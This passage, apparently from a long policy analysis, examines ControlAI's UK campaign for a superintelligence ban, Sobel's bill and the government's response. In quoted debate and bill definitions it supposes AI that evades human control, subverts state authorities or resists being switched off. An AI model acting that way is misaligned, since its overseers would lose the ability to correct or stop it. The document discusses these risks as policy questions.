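| People's Pledge | Backing for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Membership of a party group | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signatures on open letters | About 50 MPs | About 3 years |
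| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signatures on an online pledge | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Voters' pledges | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | More than 375 | 40 years |
| The Big Ask, by Friends of the Earth | Signatures on a Commons motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, a pace matched only by the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. That was about 31 a year for each of its three advisers, which lgonza and co-authors rank among the most efficient results of the campaigns they compared. They also argue that ControlAI started with none of the advantages the others had, such as politically connected founders, famous early backers or an established organisation. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways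 to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

The authors are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism. Their figures on ControlAI come from its impact report, its website and its staff. Anyone can check the signatures against the public list, but outsiders cannot check the conversion rate or the number of supporters won by email.

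The speed ranking depends on the start date and on whether peers are counted. It counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to that September. Counting from then gives about 75 supporters a year, fewer than the People's Pledge. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, whereas about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the Lords. ControlAI gained roughly 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge.

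The claim about efficiency has a similar problem, because the data cannot show which campaign did better. By the paper's own estimate, Zero Hour employed one or two people on parliamentary work, so each of them recruited between 22 and 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI's figure of 31 is in the middle of that range.

Signing a Commons motion of the kind the Big Ask used is a very small commitment for an MP, as lgonza points out, and joining a parliamentary group is only a slightly bigger one. But the assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. Zero Hour sought support for a particular bill, whose contents an opponent could attack, whereas ControlAI sought support for a statement calling on the government to keep a promise, which leaves the contents of the law open.

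ControlAI also had more help at the start than the paper acknowledges. It had no allies in Parliament, but it had a warning signed by some of the most famous people in the field, and the governing party had already promised to regulate. But most of the other campaigns worked on subjects that MPs had been discussing for decades, while hardly any legislator had spoken publicly about extinction from AI. The paper also compares ControlAI with well-known, relatively successful campaigns, so a place near the top is still a good result for such a small team.

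The conclusion about funding goes much further than the evidence. The assessment compares staff numbers but not budgets, so it cannot establish cost-effectiveness. It also counts signatures, although donors would be paying for policy change. The assessment acknowledges this second limitation. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, but ControlAI had achieved nothing comparable by May 2026. It could point to two debates in the Lords, an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered, and 20 public statements on extinction risk that followed from its briefings. If each statement came from a different supporter, about one in six supporters had taken the fourth step.

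### Who gets to see ministers

Government transparency records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. The ratio implies about 36 meetings for those outside industry, not 28, but the imbalance is large with either figure.

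lgonza cautions that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Hearing from companies is also part of a minister's job and does not by itself prove undue influence. Many of the 530 meetings may have had nothing to do with safety rules, since a company that wants to build a data centre would also appear in the records. But the figures do show a weakness in ControlAI's position. Its advisers have briefed the prime minister's office and won over dozens of backbenchers, yet they have had almost no recorded access to the ministers who would have to propose a law.

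## The bill to ban superintelligence and the government's answer

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament had almost no access to ministers, so they had to use the procedures open to other members. In 2026 they tried most of these: short debates, questions, an amendment and finally a bill. A peer whom ControlAI had helped was already asking for a ban in January, while other supporters were still asking for the regulation that Labour had promised.

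### From regulation to prohibition

Sobel first called for regulation. In the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he complained that the government had introduced no bill more than a year after its manifesto promised one. He wanted the new rules to steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence, which the manifesto had not mentioned.

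On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate in the Lords and thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Sobel's bill later covered the second and third requests but not the first.

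Lord Leong, replying for the government, promised neither a ban nor a general AI law. He said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that it would be "very difficult for us to have one AI regulation Bill". When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers a free pass, Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

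Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, also thanked ControlAI when he opened a debate on 29 January about an international moratorium. His request was softer than Fairfax's, because his moratorium could end if researchers found a safe and controllable way to develop superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, declined to speculate about new legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

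On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked for still less than a ban, requesting independent testing of AI before and after release and a date for regulation. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong told her that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, but he gave no date for regulation and said only that the government would legislate "where necessary". Berger supports ControlAI's campaign, but she said nothing in the exchange to show that the group prompted her question.

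In March, ControlAI worked with Sobel on new clause 12 (NC12), the amendment on emergency data-centre shutdowns that they proposed for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the clause could also put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition covers AI that can endanger national security on its own, evade human control and destabilise relations between countries.

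An off switch is hard to reconcile with the rest of the campaign's case. Fairfax had told the Lords that superintelligent systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". If he was right, NC12 would help only against weaker systems, or against a dangerous one caught early. When the Prime Minister's Office described the cybersecurity bill at the end of November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it listed tougher rules for data centres, a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks and larger fines, but no emergency shutdown power.

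### What the bill would prohibit

ControlAI published its draft of the ASI bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* names one of the lawyers who helped, Daniel Greenberg. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

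It is hard to confirm that Sobel's bill is identical to ControlAI's draft, because a Ten Minute Rule bill needs only a title when an MP introduces it, and the full text often follows much later. UK Parliament (2026) listed the motion in its agenda only as "Artificial superintelligence". But Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's news report, quotes a legal definition that matches ControlAI's except that one word is singular instead of plural. It also describes the same main parts: a ban, controls on precursors, criminal penalties and a duty to seek a treaty. The details below come from ControlAI's draft.

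ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously harm UK security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Courts could apply this definition without measuring intelligence, but it differs a good deal from the usual meaning of the word. For example, a system more intelligent than every scientist would be legal if it had no means of obstructing the state, while a hacking system that could paralyse the police might be illegal even if it could do little else.

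The draft would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop such a system or help develop one. Deploying or operating one would be a separate crime. A developer who acted intentionally could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary industry code as a defence.

Because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, most of the law's immediate effect would come from its rules on precursors, the inputs and abilities that could lead to one.

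| Precursor | What it includes | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Major suppliers must record and report who uses it | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them | Fine set by the Home Secretary |
| Accelerants | AI research carried out largely by AI | Banned | Up to life imprisonment |

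The penalty for breaking the rules on skills could go well beyond a fine, because the draft treats any activity designed to materially improve one of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A security firm that trained an AI to break into networks unaided, so that it could find its clients' weak points, might therefore commit a serious crime even if it had no interest in superintelligence. So might a company that trained AI agents to earn and spend large sums on their own. The bans would also bind the Crown, so they would cover the government's own military and intelligence research.

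The ban on automated research may have a loophole. It applies only if AI shapes the direction of the work and no human has approved that direction before each important stage. For the four skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the rule on research has no such wording, so a laboratory could argue that a quick signature at each stage was enough.

The Home Secretary would enforce the law, although another department has led on AI policy. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch. The Home Secretary could suspend risky work. If a precursor skill neared a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also give emergency orders, even to a company that had broken no rule. Each order could last up to six months and be renewed. A public body could take over some of these powers. AISI would be an obvious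 candidate, but the draft does not name it.

For the most serious offences, individuals would face up to life in prison and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data and equipment, and normally destroy them. Employees who took part in a company's crime would be guilty too, unless they could show that they had not intended it, could not have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

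The draft contains some mistakes. The clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment and creates no offence. The law would also take effect three months after it passed, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up protection for whistleblowers and for people who reported their own accidents. MPs could easily fix both problems in committee if the bill got that far.

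Internationally, the government would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence everywhere, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament. It would also have to prepare plans in case someone abroad was about to build a superintelligence, and test those plans every six months.

### The letter and the reply

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter.

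On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. After the letter, the government still held that the bill was not the right approach. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This does not commit the government to anything, but it is a little more open than Leong's defence of existing regulators in January.

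The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading, the first real debate on its contents, on Friday 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it. Six days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before. Backbench bills without government support often fail without a debate because time runs out or a single MP objects.

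### The arguments over a ban

Critics of a ban often start with the definition. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, argued in January that regulation would always lag behind the technology without an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that AI already in use has the traits the American bill's sponsors want to forbid.

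The complaint has less force against ControlAI's draft. Some current AI agents can already break into computer systems, and the draft forbids developers to improve that skill materially rather than outlawing every system that has it. This would hold dangerous abilities near their present level. It is still hard to decide what counts as a material improvement. The draft leaves that to the judgement of an expert evaluator, with official thresholds as evidence, but a developer facing prison would want a clearer line. General improvements are even harder to deal with, because a model that becomes better at programming will probably also become better at hacking, and the draft would require developers to manage such side effects. In practice, the draft might restrict much more than AI built to be dangerous.

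A British ban would also have little direct effect on developers abroad. The draft covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in the UK. That would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and companies that use British data centres, but a developer could move the work elsewhere. Lord Markham, a Conservative, warned that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on, since superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at AISI, thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones considered one desirable but expected the US to obstruct it while Donald Trump was president.

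Supporters see the ban as a first step towards international action. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argued that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and take the lead internationally, as it had done by hosting the first AI safety summit. Hunt compared this to the British rule that scientists may not grow human embryos for research beyond 14 days. An official inquiry proposed that limit when embryos survived in the laboratory for only about two days, and it became a model for other countries. On enforcement, Lord Goldsmith pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chip-making machines and huge data centres, which governments can monitor. This is a good answer to Markham's point about al-Qaeda, at least while advanced AI needs so much hardware, but a weaker one on the US and China, which control plenty of hardware themselves.

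Supporters also draw too much hope from historical examples. Hunt cited the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties of the 1980s and 1990s. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. He told the Lords that every country had signed it within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Industry could also replace the gases with other chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable substitute for the military and economic lead it might have gained.

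A British ban is therefore useful mainly if it persuades other governments. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their American bill two weeks after Sobel's, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), but Out-Law thought it unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. Hunt and others were encouraged by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. His position supports a treaty but gives DeepMind no reason to accept a ban that applies only in Britain.

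The government's reliance on existing regulators is easier to criticise. Lloyd listed their work in January, including data protection guidance, Ofcom's plans for online safety and a review of AI in finance. None of it gives anyone the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. AISI tests models, but companies take part voluntarily. Clement-Jones argued that controlling how people use a system, sector by sector, is hopeless once the system is more intelligent than its regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate regulation. It focused on discrimination, privacy and compensation for harm, so it is good evidence of gaps in the present system but offers little on superintelligence. Parliament could close the biggest gaps, such as voluntary testing, without banning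 anything.

Peers disagreed most about timing. Fairfax thought superintelligence might arrive by 2030, and Baroness Cass feared that governments had less than five years to act. Lord Ranger of Northwood told the Lords in February that most experts expected AI to overtake humans between 2040 and 2045, if at all. His estimate looked much less reliable by the end of November, because AISI had told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

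Faster progress does not show that AI will kill everyone. UnHerd (2026) doubted that even a superintelligence could, because humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. The comparison is weak because none of those disasters could anticipate what people would do and work around it. But Sobel overstated the evidence for his own side. UnHerd quotes him as saying that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10% to 25%, whereas Fairfax had attributed that range only to the chief executive of Anthropic.

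### The government changes its tone

In the autumn, pressure for new rules also came from outside the campaign. On 14 October the Commons business committee announced an inquiry into AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) gives the reasons for the inquiry as whistleblowers' testimony, the resignations of safety experts and warnings from security officials. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had told the committee why they had left. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had been planning a hearing since at least mid-September, shortly after Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham, but there is no documented link between his plans and either of them.

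The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's controls on AI. For example, the government has no legal right of access to models and no general power to stop dangerous work. The committee also wanted independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, enforceable containment during training and protection for whistleblowers. ControlAI's draft covers several of the same points. But the committee was mostly concerned with supervising companies as they continue to develop advanced AI, while ControlAI wants some of that development to end.

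Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured the Commons debate on 19 November. Davies reported beforehand that Lake would call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. These requests are close to ControlAI's, and all of Plaid's MPs support the campaign statement. However, Davies does not mention ControlAI having any role in securing the debate.

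Burnham went further than his ministers when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from AISI, signed by its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

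Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement:

- people must be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene
- developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from bad actors

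He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He announced no new legal duty for AI developers and no limit on what they may build.

The first principle comes closest to ControlAI's position. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as the group believes, a government that enforced the principle strictly would have to forbid building one. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He was particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human involvement, which ControlAI's draft would criminalise, but his answer was oversight and international standards.

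Burnham told MPs that his announcement was based on input from AISI, conversations with other leaders and talks with AI companies, some of which had told him governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic two days earlier. He also cited AI-assisted cyberattacks, with organisations reporting more in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI had probably made easier. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, but Burnham did not credit the committee with any of them. King Charles had also been bringing people together on the subject, and on 4 December he and technology leaders presented their own principles for avoiding "existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

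Burnham did not name ControlAI among his reasons. He said he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. That same month, the 70 MPs and peers asked him to use the presidency for a treaty. Their letter may have encouraged him, but they wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, whereas he has offered talks on how to keep AI under control.
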